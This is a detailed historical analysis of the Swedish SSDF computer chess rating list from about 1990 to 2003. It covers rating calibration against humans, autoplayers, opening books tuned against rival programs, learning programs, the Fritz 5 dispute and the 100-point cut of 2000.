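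After 1991 there were no new games against humans to set the list's level. According to Sonas, top Mephisto and Fidelity machines with 68020 processors had played the last ones, against people with fairly low ratings. The best such machine on the 1990 list, the Portorose, was rated 2116. By April 1995 Genius on a Pentium was rated 323 points higher, a gap based entirely on games between computers. An error that the yearly adjustments had kept small could now grow with each new generation of machines, until the SSDF lowered the whole list by 100 points in August 2000.

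Kaufman was still discussing the question thirty years later, in the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020). Another poster there estimated that modern computer lists stretch human rating differences by a factor of 1.5 between 2600 and 3500. Between 1900 and 2600, the same poster found the opposite, with human ratings further apart than computer ones, and was unsure how to interpret it. These estimates are for other lists and much later programs. But the best machines on the Swedish list of the early 1990s were rated in the lower range, and the poster's result for that range suggests that a single factor for all levels is too simple.

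### The Novag effect

Irazoqui and Kaufman thought that games between computers distorted the whole scale. The "Novag effect" was a narrower claim that Novag's machines did better against people than against other computers. If so, the Swedish list was unfair to Novag and misleading for anyone who wanted to play against its machines.

The claim is somewhat plausible, since a program's style could be harder for people to handle than for other programs. International Players Chess News observed that a computer's rating was less stable than a person's, partly because it depended on whether the opponent was a strategic or a tactical player. Grottling, however, suspected that the claim came mainly from Novag's publicity department.

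He conceded one case, the Super Constellation of 1984, which had done better against people than against later computers. He thought this was because other makers had evidently used it as a test opponent. Rival computers tuned to beat it took points that no human player would have.

The Super Constellation's American and Swedish ratings nearly agree after correcting for the SSDF's later reductions. The machine earned 2018 in its official American test against people, which is 1868 on the Swedish scale after subtracting the SSDF's 150 points. The Swedish list of 1990 has it at 1694, after 1,352 games against computers. Against a Swedish player rated 1800, its expected score would be 60% with a rating of 1868 and 35% with a rating of 1694. But the American test dates from the machine's early days, and by 1990 the SSDF had lowered every entry by a total of 180 to 185 points. Adding those points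 back gives 1874 to 1879.

The agreement is closer than one would expect, given that the American test has a margin of about 100 points and the conversion between the scales is rough. But the 174-point gap that seemed to need a Novag effect is no larger than the general lowering, which affected Fidelity and Mephisto just as much. The comparison also counts a little against the idea that the SSDF had started much too high, since its original level seems to have been about right for people who were new to the machine.

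Grottling found no sign that the later Novag models, such as the Forte and Super Forte, did better against people, though a real advantage would have been hard to detect. If Novag's machines had an advantage of 50 points, they would score 57% instead of 50% against people of their own listed strength. It takes between 125 and 190 games for a difference of 7 percentage points to exceed the margin of error, and the SSDF had 337 games for all makers together. Its results therefore don't support the Novag effect, but they can't exclude a moderate one. In 1995 the association still regarded all claims that certain programs were better or worse against people as unconfirmed.

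### Aegon and the American scale

With no new games of its own, the SSDF looked for reassurance in the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where computers played against people. *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* (Berliner, 1990) describes the 1990 event, in which 14 computers met 14 strong players. Hitech, a chess computer at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, finished first, playing over a trans-Atlantic network link. It beat David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, drew with Jeroen Piket, the second-best player in the Netherlands, and won three more games against Dutch masters.

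The SSDF wrote in 1995 that its ratings were "fairly consistent" with the Aegon results, but gave no figures. A tournament like this has an advantage over the Swedish games because its strong opponents tested the upper part of the list, where the SSDF had almost no human results. But each computer played only a handful of games. Even if a third of the games are drawn, five games leave a margin of error of about 310 points for one machine. If all 14 computers played five each, their average would still be uncertain by almost 70 points. Several years of results together could have revealed an error as large as Irazoqui's at the top of the list, but would be much less likely to reveal one the size of Kaufman's. The players were also not Swedish, and their ratings came from outside the Swedish system.

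That last problem was worst for American readers, since the SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. *The Bratko Kopec Test Recalibrated* derived ratings from test positions. Four of the programs it rated were also on the Swedish list, so its ratings provide a rough outside comparison.

| Program | Rating from the test | Swedish rating | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
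| M Chess | about 2300 | 2127 | 173 |
| Zarkov 2.5 | about 2200 | 2018 | 182 |
| Chessmaster 3000 | about 2200 | 1938 | 262 |
| Fidelity Excel 68000 | about 2150 | 1915 | 235 |

If the test's ratings belong on the American scale, they imply a somewhat larger gap between the two scales than the SSDF estimated. The pattern still fits the association's guess that the gap was more than 150 points for ratings below 2000 and less than 150 for ratings above. With only four programs and ratings rounded to 50 points, the test can't establish much more.

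A gap between American and Swedish ratings that narrows towards the top also matters for the dispute about exaggeration. If American ratings were 180 points higher than Swedish ones at 1800 but only 120 higher at 2200, players rated 1800 and 2200 in Sweden would be 340 points apart in the United States instead of 400. An American who compared the Swedish list with American ratings would then find its differences too large by a factor of 1.18, even if the computers' games had not exaggerated them. If Kaufman arrived at 1.25 by such a comparison, most of his effect could come from differences in how the two countries rate people.

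## PC programs, automatic play and commercial pressure, 1990 to 1999

At the end of both 1990 and 1991, a Mephisto, a dedicated chess computer from Hegener & Glaser of Munich, led the list. By the end of 1993 the leader was a program that ran on an ordinary PC, and no dedicated machine led a year-end list again.

| End of year | Rating | Leader | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 2027 | Mephisto Portorose | 68020, 12 MHz |
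| 1990 | 2138 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz |
| 1991 | 2127 | Mephisto Vancouver | 68030, 36 MHz |
| 1992 | 2174 | ChessMachine Schröder 3.0 | ARM2 card, 30 MHz |
| 1993 | 2235 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486 PC, 50–66 MHz |
| 1995 | 2306 | MChess Pro 5.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz |
| 1996 | 2337 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz |
| 1997 | 2418 | Hiarcs 6.0 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz |
| 1998 | 2460 | Fritz 5.0 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz |
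| 1999 | 2594 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | AMD K6-2, 450 MHz |

The series has no entry for 1994, but Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium led the April 1995 list. The ratings in the series seem to be about 100 points lower than those printed at the time, probably because the series applies the cut made in 2000 to earlier years. The Portorose 68030, for example, was rated 2248 on the 1990 list.

### From Mephisto machines to the Pentium

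The ChessMachine, which led the list in 1992, was halfway between a dedicated chess computer and a PC program. It was a card that plugged into a PC but had its own processor. Ed Schröder, the Dutch programmer of Rebel, wrote the version that led the list. He had worked for Hegener & Glaser since 1984 and describes the company's decline in Rebel's *More stories* (2015).

His Mephisto programs had to run on an 8-bit processor at 5 MHz with 8 kilobytes of working memory. That left no room for the hash tables he wanted, which store positions the program has already searched so that it need not search them again when they arise from a different order of moves. The company thought he was asking for more money, so he bought himself a 32-bit computer and continued his work on that.

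Then the 486, Intel's standard PC processor of the early 1990s, overtook Mephisto's special hardware. A program on a floppy disk was also much cheaper than a dedicated chess computer. Hegener & Glaser's sales kept falling, and the company went bankrupt. Schröder's last two projects for the firm, the Milano and the Mephisto RISC, sold poorly.

The first version of Chess Genius for the PC cost $149 or 199 German marks. Its distributor, Ossi Weiner, later told Schröder that the price had been a guess. MChess, Hiarcs, Rebel and Fritz all charged about the same, until ChessBase, the Hamburg company behind Fritz, halved its price four or five years later.

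According to Schröder, a new game sold well for about three months and had to earn most of its annual income then. An early high rating was therefore worth a lot of money, especially as buyers had few other reliable guides. One German reviewer decided that Rebel 7 could hardly be stronger than Rebel 6 because it searched barely more positions per second. Schröder then changed the program to count some positions twice, and the same reviewer called Rebel 8 obviously stronger. By Schröder's account, both conclusions were right, as Rebel 7 was little better than Rebel 6 on the Swedish list and Rebel 8 was 65 points above Rebel 7, but the reviewer had reached them for the wrong reason.

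### What the members had at home

A dedicated machine came with its own processor, but a PC program ran on whatever computer the tester owned. In 1993 and 1994, about half of the SSDF's PC testers had a 486 at 25 or 33 MHz, and the rest had one at 50 or 66 MHz. The association combined the two faster models into one class because they differed in speed by only 5 to 10%, or about 7 rating points, and it also combined the two slower models.

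The expected difference between the two classes was 35 to 40 points. The SSDF could have tested every program in both, but a program with 300 games would then have had only 150 in each. By the SSDF's later method, that would have widened the margin of error from ±39 to ±56 points, more than the expected difference between the classes. So the SSDF usually tested each program in one class and gave the faster PCs to the programs it thought were strongest.

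Genius 2, MChess Pro 3.5, Chessmaster 4000, Hiarcs 2 and Socrates all came out at about the same time, late in 1993. The SSDF tested Hiarcs 2 and Socrates at 33 MHz rather than on its faster PCs, although Hiarcs 2 had just caused a sensation by winning the world microcomputer championship in Munich. Some readers thought this was a mistake. Hiarcs reached a rating of 2208 after 229 games. The association defended its choice, saying that Hiarcs would have reached 2250 at most on the faster PCs.

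The estimate follows from adding 35 to 40 points, but "at the most" is too strong, because with 229 games the margin of error alone is about ±45. The policy also required judging a program's strength before testing it. Since the list printed the hardware beside each rating, a careful reader could correct for the speed, but anyone who looked only at the ranking would see Hiarcs ranked too low.

Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs, sent version 2.1 when the testers had already played 150 of those games. He thought it was 10 to 15 points better. The testers did not start again, and such a small difference would not have shown in the results anyway.

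The TASC R30, a strong and expensive dedicated machine, had no entry of its own on the list. It sold badly in Sweden, no shop would lend one, and TASC lent the association ChessMachine cards instead. A few members bought an R30, but the SSDF counted their results as games by a ChessMachine at 30 to 32 MHz, so the list could not show any difference between the two products.

Even PCs with the same processor could perform differently. Fritz 4 entered the list at 2285 on a 90 MHz Pentium, in 28th place and more than 80 points below Fritz 3. Berger (1996) then complained in *Fritz 4 and the SSDF* that a PC described as a 90 MHz Pentium could perform like anything from a 66 MHz to a 120 MHz model, depending on its memory and main circuit board. At the SSDF's 70 points per doubling of speed, the two extremes are 60 points apart.

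Because Fritz 4 ran under Windows 95, it also needed at least 16 megabytes of memory to use more than its default half a megabyte of hash tables. Berger found that 32 megabytes of tables made it at least twice as fast in long games, which would be worth 70 points or more. The SSDF used the programmer Kathe Spracklen's estimate of about 7 points for each doubling of the tables, which gives about 42 points for the six doublings from half a megabyte to 32. Either figure could explain a good part of Fritz's fall, but Berger was only guessing that the Swedish PCs were short of memory.

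The association accepted that its testers' PCs differed and said it could not enforce a standard. These differences partly average out if many people test a program, but Berger pointed out that they do so less well if copy protection ties each copy to one PC.

### The autoplayer

Until late 1994, a tester had to transfer every move from one computer to the other by hand. Christian Donninger, a programmer in Vienna, automated this with AUTO232, which the SSDF began to use in November 1994. According to Rebel's *Testing procedure* (1996), the tester joined two PCs with a special serial cable, started a chess program on each and pressed a key combination. The software then played a whole match between them. AUTO232 cost about $99, including the cable.

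The SSDF required the two programs to run on separate PCs, so each could think during its opponent's turn. The program guesses the opponent's reply and starts working out its answer. If the guess is right, it has already spent several minutes on the right position. If it guesses half of the replies correctly, its average thinking time rises by half, which adds about 40 points to its rating. Sharing a PC would therefore weaken a program that guessed well more than one that guessed badly.

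With an autoplayer, two PCs could play each other day and night. A game at the tournament time control takes roughly four to six hours, so they could finish a 20-game match in about four or five days. In 1995 the SSDF reported a dramatic increase in its capacity to test PC programs, although only a few members had the equipment.

The total number of games grew more modestly. The first list of 1995 was based on 41,088 games, or about 3,700 a year since 1984. ChessBase's *Fritz back on the top* (2002) gives a total of 84,193 by 15 February 2002, or about 6,100 a year since the first 1995 list. Dedicated machines still needed people to move their pieces, and the association wanted testers for them.

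Programmers could use autoplay too, so a maker with a few pairs of PCs could play hundreds of games against every rival on the list before releasing a program.

### Books tuned to beat particular rivals

An opening book can help a program win games that it would not have won by its own calculation. The programmer looks for a line that a particular rival program plays badly and stores moves that lead to it. Testers called a collection of such moves a killer book.

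Autoplay made this almost mechanical. Dirk Frickenschmidt, a computer chess enthusiast, explained how in a message that Hyatt (1998) quotes and answers in *Re: Fritz 5 and SSDF and auto232 drivers*. The maker plays a long series against a program already on the list, throws out the losses and perhaps the draws, and copies the wins into the new program's book. When the SSDF later pairs the two, the new program repeats these genuine wins without the losses that should go with them.

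Berger picked out three Swedish match results, all on 90 MHz Pentiums, as an example of what killer books could do.

| Match | Score |
| --- | --- |
| MChess 4 – Hiarcs 3 | 6.5–13.5 |
| MChess 5 – Hiarcs 3 | 16.5–3.5 |
| MChess 5 – Hiarcs 4 | 6.5–13.5 |

By Elo's formula, MChess 5 did almost 400 rating points better against Hiarcs 3 than MChess 4 had. Hiarcs 4 then did almost 400 rating points better against MChess 5 than Hiarcs 3 had. No program improved that much between versions, and luck would very rarely change the score of a 20-game match by ten game points. Berger chose these matches because they were extreme, but the opening books are still by far the best explanation.

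Berger also thought that killer books made a program's rating fall as the program aged. A new program could beat the rivals its book was prepared against, but later programs came with lines prepared against it. This would add to the fall that early luck already causes in new leaders' ratings.

The SSDF disliked killer books but saw no practical way to ban them, since somebody would protest if it threw out the games. It relied on its wide choice of opponents, new and old, to limit their effect. Grottling had told Mally in 1990 that an opening that worked against one computer could do badly against two others, and that nobody had time to prepare a book for 40 rivals.

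A hypothetical case can be used to estimate how much protection this gave. Suppose a program plays 20 games against each of 15 opponents and would score 50% without any preparation. A tuned book then turns one even match into a 16.5–3.5 win, the score MChess 5 made against Hiarcs 3, and has no effect on the other matches.

| Opponents the book is tuned against | Extra points in 300 games | Gain in rating |
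| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 45 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 76 |

As Grottling said, one prepared match has little effect on a program's rating when it is counted with all the others. Five prepared matches have a larger effect, and in the mid-1990s a maker could cover most of the serious competition by preparing against MChess, Hiarcs, Rebel, Genius and Fritz. Grottling's argument about the time preparation took was good in 1990, when someone had to play the preparatory games by hand, but it was much weaker by 1998.

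An anecdote from ChessBase supports both halves of his argument. Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase wrote that before the 1997 world microcomputer championship in Paris, the company played about 400 games at 15 minutes each against Genius 5 to see which openings suited Fritz. Fritz scored about 80% with Black in the Caro-Kann Defence and perhaps 30% in the French, so ChessBase picked its openings accordingly. Neither Genius nor Rebel took part in Paris, and Fritz finished 16th. Immel (1997), in *Fritz 5 in Paris*, also called its results disappointing. One tournament is a small sample, but preparing against Genius clearly did not put Fritz ahead of the other programs. Genius 5 was still on the Swedish list, however, so the same preparation could help Fritz there.

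Berger also worried that programs did not play the same opponents equally often. MChess 5 had beaten the Novag Sapphire, a much weaker dedicated machine, by 19.5–0.5, whereas Rebel 6 had played it only 4 times and Rebel 7 only 8. But a big win raises a program's rating only if the score is higher than expected. With a rating gap of 400 points, MChess should have scored about 18.2, so it scored 1.3 points more than expected. Over 300 games, that adds about 3 points to its rating, far less than a successful killer book would add.

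Sets of test positions, the main alternative to the list, were no less vulnerable to special preparation. Schröder admitted that Rebel 6 contained three of the 30 positions in the BT-2630 test, which a German magazine used for its own ranking. He said they were left over from an experiment with learning and that he had been unwilling to restart production to remove them.

### Programs that learned between games

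By 1998 the newest programs could change their opening books automatically. A learning program records its games, returns to opening lines that won and avoids lines that lost, but it does not become better at calculating moves.

In *Re: SSDF and the programmers*, Schröder (1998) quoted, from memory, scores from his own tests of Rebel 9. The opponents are anonymous.

| Opponent | Learning in use | Rebel 9's score |
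| --- | --- | --- |
| Program X, which cannot learn | none | 24–16 |
| Program X | Rebel only | 33–7 |
| Program Y, which can learn | none | 22–18 |
| Program Y | Y only | 20–20 |
| Program Y | Rebel only | 29–11 |
| Program Y | both | 27–13 |

Learning raised Rebel's advantage over X from 70 rating points to 269. Many of the extra wins repeated games Rebel had already won. Learning helped less against Y, but Rebel still gained when both programs learned, because its method was better.

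In a third test, program Z learned and Rebel did not. Rebel won the first 30 games 24–6, but its score fell in every later round of 30, and it lost the fifth 12–18. Schröder then had Z play 200 games against a different opponent. Afterwards Rebel beat Z heavily again, because Z had lost what it learned about Rebel while learning about the other opponent.

These results undermine two of the SSDF's answers from 1995. If one side deliberately repeats its wins, repeated wins and repeated losses no longer balance, contrary to what the SSDF had argued. Schröder's company left duplicate games out of its own tests.

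The old programs that were meant to protect the list against tuned books usually could not learn, so a new program could beat them repeatedly with the same line. Schröder complained that this produced incredible scores when the SSDF paired new learning programs with old ones. These losses lower an old program's rating even though it plays exactly as well as before. They therefore widen the rating gap between old and new programs, which is worse for anyone measuring progress over many years than a bias between two products of the same season.

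Schröder's matches probably exaggerate what happened in Sweden. An SSDF match lasted only 20 games, and a program would normally begin with an empty memory on each new tester's PC, so Program Z would have had little time to catch up. But Rebel's 33–7 result took only 40 games, and a maker could ship a book that already contained the lessons of hundreds of games.

Schröder called learning for computer matches a cheat, accepted his share of the blame and said he would stop supporting it. He wanted the list to compare engines, the parts of the programs that search for moves. Enrique Irazoqui disagreed and thought the list should compare whole programs. He argued that openings, learning and endgame tables are all part of chess, and that learning also stops a program from losing the same game to a human 100 times. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, similarly argued that a program that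 keeps losing the same way deserves its low rating and that its programmer should fix it.

Irazoqui and Hyatt have the better argument when a contest is between current programs, because the programs' authors can all respond. Their argument doesn't work for a 1991 program whose author stopped working on it long ago.

### Free copies and commercial interests

The SSDF turned away testers with a commercial interest, but it could not be fully independent of the companies because it needed their products. Vendors lent it one or two machines of a new model, which was usually enough. For a PC program, it needed about ten original diskettes for 15 to 20 testers, which would have cost roughly $1,500 at $149 each.

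Most programmers sent several diskettes as soon as they could, and the SSDF thanked Richard Lang of Genius, Uniacke, Schröder and three others by name. ChessBase was slow to send Fritz 3 in 1994 but eventually supplied two diskettes. In the discussion of Berger's article, a reader cited the association's magazine *PLY* for the claim that ChessBase had sent neither Fritz 3 nor Fritz 4, which delayed the ratings by many months. The accounts disagree about Fritz 3, but either way a company could postpone a bad rating by not sending its program.

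Companies also complained of bias. Grottling dismissed the *Modul* article about Novag's Super Expert B as the company's own view. This identified the source of the complaint but didn't settle whether it was justified. Agreement between several testers of the same machine would have been better evidence.

### The Fritz 5 dispute of 1998

ChessBase cooperated with the SSDF over Fritz 5, but on its own terms. The program took first place on the list of 22 February 1998. Ossi Weiner, who distributed the competing program Chess Genius, published an open letter to the SSDF on 10 March (the date given by the wiki page *SSDF*). A week later, he set out his charges at length in *The Fritz 5 scandal* (Weiner, 1998).

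Weiner's main complaint was that the SSDF had tested a version of Fritz 5 that nobody could buy. It had a different program file, which would not run with less than 64 megabytes of memory or without special opening books. It used endgame databases and the Powerbook, a large add-on opening book that ChessBase did not normally supply with Fritz. It also played through ChessBase's own autoplayer, which the company did not make available to others. According to Weiner, the SSDF had always tested products in the form available to the public, and ChessBase had pressed it to make an exception. He blamed the company more than the volunteers, who he thought had only wanted to be friendly.

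Some of these advantages were probably small. Having 64 megabytes instead of 32 would be worth about 7 points by the SSDF's rule of thumb. Other programs may also have had some of the same advantages. The year-end series lists the hardware as "49MB" for Hiarcs 6 and "67MB" for Fritz 5. PCs did not come with such amounts, so these are presumably averages over several testers' machines, and an average of 49 suggests that Hiarcs also played many of its games with 64 megabytes.

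The Powerbook could have mattered much more, particularly if, as Weiner assumed, ChessBase had built it from test games against the other programs on the list. Wüllenweber's anecdote proves that the company prepared in this way for Paris, but not what it put into the Powerbook.

Weiner's most serious accusation was that the autoplayer had access to the opponent's computer and could override some of its files, since saving games no longer worked. He asked whether it might also interfere with learning or the time controls, but gave no example of a move or a result that it had changed. His statistical evidence was that Fritz did 80 to 100 points worse in games played by hand. In 134 such games by the British tester Eric Hallsworth and readers of his magazine *Selective Search*, Fritz came only fourth.

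A sample of 134 games has a margin of error of about ±50 to ±60 points, depending on the number of draws, and the Swedish rating also had a margin of error. A gap of 80 to 100 points is therefore somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. The autoplayer was not necessarily the cause, because the hand-played games could also have differed in opponents, opening books and hardware.

Irazoqui's tests come closer to isolating it. He gave Fritz the Powerbook and 64 to 100 megabytes of memory on a 200 MHz Pentium MMX, and it still scored slightly under 50% in about 50 games against strong rivals. Weiner converted this score to a rating of 2520, but with 50 games the margin of error is at least ±79 points. If the year-end series is 100 points below the rating level of the time, Fritz's 2460 for 1998 corresponds to about 2560, which is well within that margin of Weiner's figure.

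ChessBase had a sensible reason to keep its autoplayer private. Any maker that released one let competitors play thousands of games against its program and tune their opening books against it. Weiner himself said that this had happened to Genius 5, which lost many points on the list after Lang made a version for the standard autoplayer generally available. Frickenschmidt detested the tuning but understood why programmers feared it. He also praised ChessBase's autoplayer for changing colours after every game. But Schröder and Weiner found it unfair that secrecy protected Fritz from rivals while ChessBase could still prepare against them.

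The company's supporters also pointed to a precedent. No autoplayer existed for Windows programs in 1995, so Lang gave the SSDF a DOS version of Genius 4, which did not go on sale until 1997. Weiner replied that the association had asked for it, that the engine and opening book were identical to the Windows version's, and that the speed differed by less than 2%. This is a good answer to the charge that Genius had gained an advantage, but it also means the SSDF had already tested a version the public could not buy, contrary to the rule Weiner said the association had always followed.

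The quarrel spread through the German magazines. The headings collected with Liebert (1998), *Eine Frage der Ehre*, mention a reply in the April issue of *Rochade Europa* by Frederic Friedel and Dieter Steinwender, of ChessBase and the magazine *Computer-Schach & Spiele*. They were answering a separate accusation that the British grandmaster John Nunn had secretly designed a test for chess programs to favour Fritz 5. Friedel worked for ChessBase and edited the magazine, so neither side of the argument was commercially neutral.

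Weiner wanted the SSDF to refuse any autoplayer that was not on sale. He also offered 3,000 marks, about $1,600, to the first person to write an autoplayer that could connect Fritz to all the other leading programs. Keith Ian Price, another participant in the online discussion, suggested an open standard that would detect repeated losses and make the offending program forfeit the games. Hyatt thought this policing was silly and that supporting DOS, two kinds of Windows and all the different hardware would be much harder than it sounded.

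On 13 April Jeroen Noomen posted a proposal for new SSDF testing methods. He was himself the author of Rebel's opening book and, by Rebel's account, spent over 700 hours a year on it. In the same year he put together 50 balanced opening positions, which Schröder used to improve Rebel, according to Rebel's *His complete work*. If both programs have to start from positions like these and play each one with both colours, a tuned book is useless. Other engine competitions later used set openings for this reason, but the SSDF's programs still played from their own books in 2012.

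Fritz stayed at the top after the argument. Thoralf Karlsson, the SSDF's chairman, counted 15 first places for programs by Fritz's author, Frans Morsch, on the 22 lists up to February 2002. Fritz 5 is unlikely to have owed everything to its special treatment, given such a long run over several versions, but the run doesn't show how many points the treatment added. The SSDF's choice of PC probably also helped a little. *Re: books and final final final explanations* (Frickenschmidt, 1998) quoted Berger's finding that Fritz ran 25 to 30% faster on the 200 MHz Pentium MMX than on AMD's K6 at the same clock speed, which is worth about 25 points.

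ChessBase made use of the result. A 1999 description of Fritz on the Game-AI Forum lists its lead on the "prestigious Swedish rating list" among its successes, along with its 1995 world championship.

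## The 100-point cut of 2000 and the end of comparison with human players

At the end of 1999 Chess Tiger led the list with a printed rating of about 2700. A grandmaster with that rating would have been average in the field at Dortmund the following July, which included some of the world's best players. Members of the Computer Chess Club, an internet forum, kept arguing about whether such ratings were inflated. Silver (1999), in *SSDF ratings are 100% accurate*, replied that they were not, because they only described how programs would do against other programs on the list. This is true of the differences between entries, but the SSDF had set the list's overall level using games against people and told readers that it was realistic, so that level could be wrong.

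### The decision and the games behind it

The SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points in its list of 4 August 2000. In a statement that Sonas reprinted, Thoralf Karlsson said it had become more and more obvious that the best programs on the latest hardware did not do as well against people as the list implied. He suggested that Swedish and international ratings might differ, that people might have learned how to play against computers, or that games between computers might spread the ratings too widely. He did not know which of these causes, or what combination of them, was responsible.

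The SSDF had no recent human games of its own, so Karlsson used a collection that Chris Carson had compiled from public events. He called them tournament games, so they were not blitz, but their time controls may have varied. The human players had ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation. The SSDF therefore switched from Swedish to international ratings for its comparison with humans, and some of the 100 points may just be the difference between the two scales.

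Walter Koroljow, another forum member, analysed Carson's data twice that summer. *Quantitative Implications of Chris Carsons' data* (Koroljow, 2000) covers 154 games played after May 1997, and *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data* (Koroljow, 2000) covers 168. In the larger set the programs won 78 games, drew 60 and lost 30, a score of 64.3% against opponents with an average rating of 2419. The opponents' ratings ranged from 2035 to 2795. These are some of the larger groups of games, with averages calculated from Koroljow's data.

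| Program | Hardware | Games | Opponents' average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Junior 6 | eight 500 MHz processors | 9 | 2702 |
| Fritz 6 | multiprocessor | 9 | 2548 |
| P.ConNerS | multiprocessor | 22 | 2492 |
| Hiarcs 6 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 8 | 2489 |
| Rebel Century | Pentium III, 500 MHz | 10 | 2387 |
| Chessmaster 6000 | Pentium II, 450 MHz | 7 | 2268 |

A single program would have needed a rating of 2542 to get the same total score, and Koroljow's 95% range for that rating was 2504 to 2579. Averaging the opponents' ratings first, as the SSDF did on its own list, gives a lower figure of 2521.

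Karlsson used a somewhat different selection, which Sonas put at about 100 games from 1997 to 2000 against human opponents whose ratings averaged below 2400. Only the Dortmund tournament, where Deep Junior played, and the Dutch championship, where Fritz played, had really strong opposition. Koroljow left out two of the Dutch games because they lasted no more than four moves.

Even with all 168 games, chance alone leaves the level uncertain by almost 40 points either way. Programs running on several processors or on unknown machines played about a third of the games, whereas the SSDF's PCs had one processor each. Karlsson had to guess how many points the difference in hardware was worth, which adds to the uncertainty.

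Whether Deep Junior's result at Dortmund supports the cut depends on how much speed its eight processors are assumed to have added. Crowther (2000), in *THE WEEK IN CHESS 297*, reported that the program scored 50%, a performance rating of 2702. In January 2003 the SSDF rated Junior 6 at 2590 on a single 450 MHz processor, equivalent to 2690 before the cut. If eight processors were five times as fast as one, the SSDF's figure of 70 points per doubling would add about 160 points. The predicted rating would then be 2750 on the new scale and 2850 on the old one, which favours the cut. If they only doubled the speed, the predictions would be 2660 and 2760, and the result would fall between them. The margin of error for nine games is about 200 points.

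The collection as a whole supports the cut better than Dortmund does. After the cut, Hiarcs 6 on a 200 MHz Pentium was rated about 2420 and Junior 6 on the SSDF's PC 2590, so the pooled result of 2542 falls between an older program and a recent one. Without the cut, they would have been rated about 2520 and 2690, and 2542 would have been near the bottom of that range, even though many of the games were played on faster hardware than the SSDF's. The old ratings were clearly too high for these programs, but the evidence is too rough to distinguish a cut of 100 points from one of 70 or 130.

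### What lowering every rating can repair

Subtracting 100 points from every entry would be the right correction if Swedish ratings were all 100 points too high compared with FIDE's. It would also work if people had learned to play equally well against all computers. But it cannot narrow rating differences that games between computers have exaggerated.

Here is a made-up example. Suppose the list is exactly right at 2000 but stretches all differences by Larry Kaufman's factor of 1.25.

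| Rating before the cut | Correct rating against people | Rating after the cut | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2700 | 2560 | 2600 | 40 too high |
| 2500 | 2400 | 2400 | none |
| 2000 | 2000 | 1900 | 100 too low |
| 1700 | 1760 | 1600 | 160 too low |

The cut makes the top entry more accurate but the bottom one less accurate. A person rated 1760 should score 50% against the weakest of these machines, but after the cut the list would predict 72%.

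Exaggeration of this kind could explain the whole cut. The year-end leader's rating rose by 467 points between 1991 and 1999. By Kaufman's factor of 1.25, the real gain against people would have been 374 points, so the top of the list would have been 93 points too high by 1999. Enrique Irazoqui's factor of two would have made it 234 points too high, which is hard to reconcile with Carson's games. The size of the cut fits Kaufman's factor but doesn't prove it right, because learning by human players or a difference between the rating scales could have produced the same 100 points.

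The choice of explanation matters most for the old dedicated machines. Games by Mephisto and Fidelity machines had set the level in 1991, and the cut now lowered these machines' ratings by 100 points without any new games. The new ratings were fairer if people had learned to beat the machines, but if the problem was exaggerated rating differences, the SSDF had replaced correct ratings with wrong ones.

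In May, replying to someone who wanted a cut of about 200 points, Tomic (2000) had argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low. Tomic's reason was that programs are all good at short-range tactics and poor at strategy, whereas people differ from one another in more ways.

Tomic proposed keeping the results but replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300. A 76% score would then mean a gap of 100 to 150 points instead of 200. This amounts to assuming that the list exaggerated rating differences by a factor of 1.33 to 2.

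This addresses the right problem, but the SSDF would have needed recent human games at both ends of the list to find the right number. Carson had almost none at the lower end. Apart from the matches of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the only older results Koroljow mentioned were nine games from 1990 by one program on a 25 MHz 486. Tomic's scale would also have confused anyone who used the list to predict games between programs. With 300 in the formula, a program that scored 76% against another would be rated 150 points higher, but a reader using the ordinary Elo table would expect it to score 70%. A uniform cut did not change those predictions.

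### Grandmasters against programs in 2002 and 2003

In July 2003 the top rating passed 2800 for the first time, despite the cut. Only Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik had ever reached a FIDE rating that high, so the list now implied that a program on an ordinary PC was about as strong as the two best players in the world. *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003) collected non-blitz events in which a computer on state-of-the-art hardware faced players rated 2700 or more. The last seven matches had all been drawn.

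One of them was Kasparov's match with Deep Junior, a multiprocessor program, in early 2003. According to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003), Kasparov won the first game, lost the third and drew the other four. Taken at face value, the match puts Deep Junior above 2800, with a margin of error of about 170 points. The SSDF rated the single-processor Junior 7 at 2686 that January, according to ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003). The new level was therefore not obviously too high for predicting results against the best players.

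The programs did less well against weaker players than their ratings implied. Sonas calculated how top computers had performed against all human opponents, and his figures can be compared with the leading ratings on the list, all of which reflect the 100-point cut.

| Period | Performance against people | Leading SSDF rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–97 | 2444 | 2337 (end of 1996) |
| 1998–2000 | 2647 | 2594 (end of 1999) |
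| 2001–03 | 2709 | 2754 (January 2003) |

Computers gained 265 points against people while the top of the list rose by 417, or 1.6 times as much. This ratio is only a rough estimate of how much the list exaggerated their progress, because the programs, hardware and opponents changed between periods, but it supports Sonas's view that the list had started to drift upwards again. The computers' last gain against people, of 62 points, came entirely from games against lower-rated players, while players above 2550 were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier.

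A program had no single rating against people. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, described two tournaments in Argentina where Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 each time. Its opponents averaged 2445 in one and 120 points less in the other, so its performance ratings were about 2740 and 2620. In general, Sonas found that the strongest computers did worse than expected when they were rated more than 100 points above their opponents, and better than expected against players rated above 2600.

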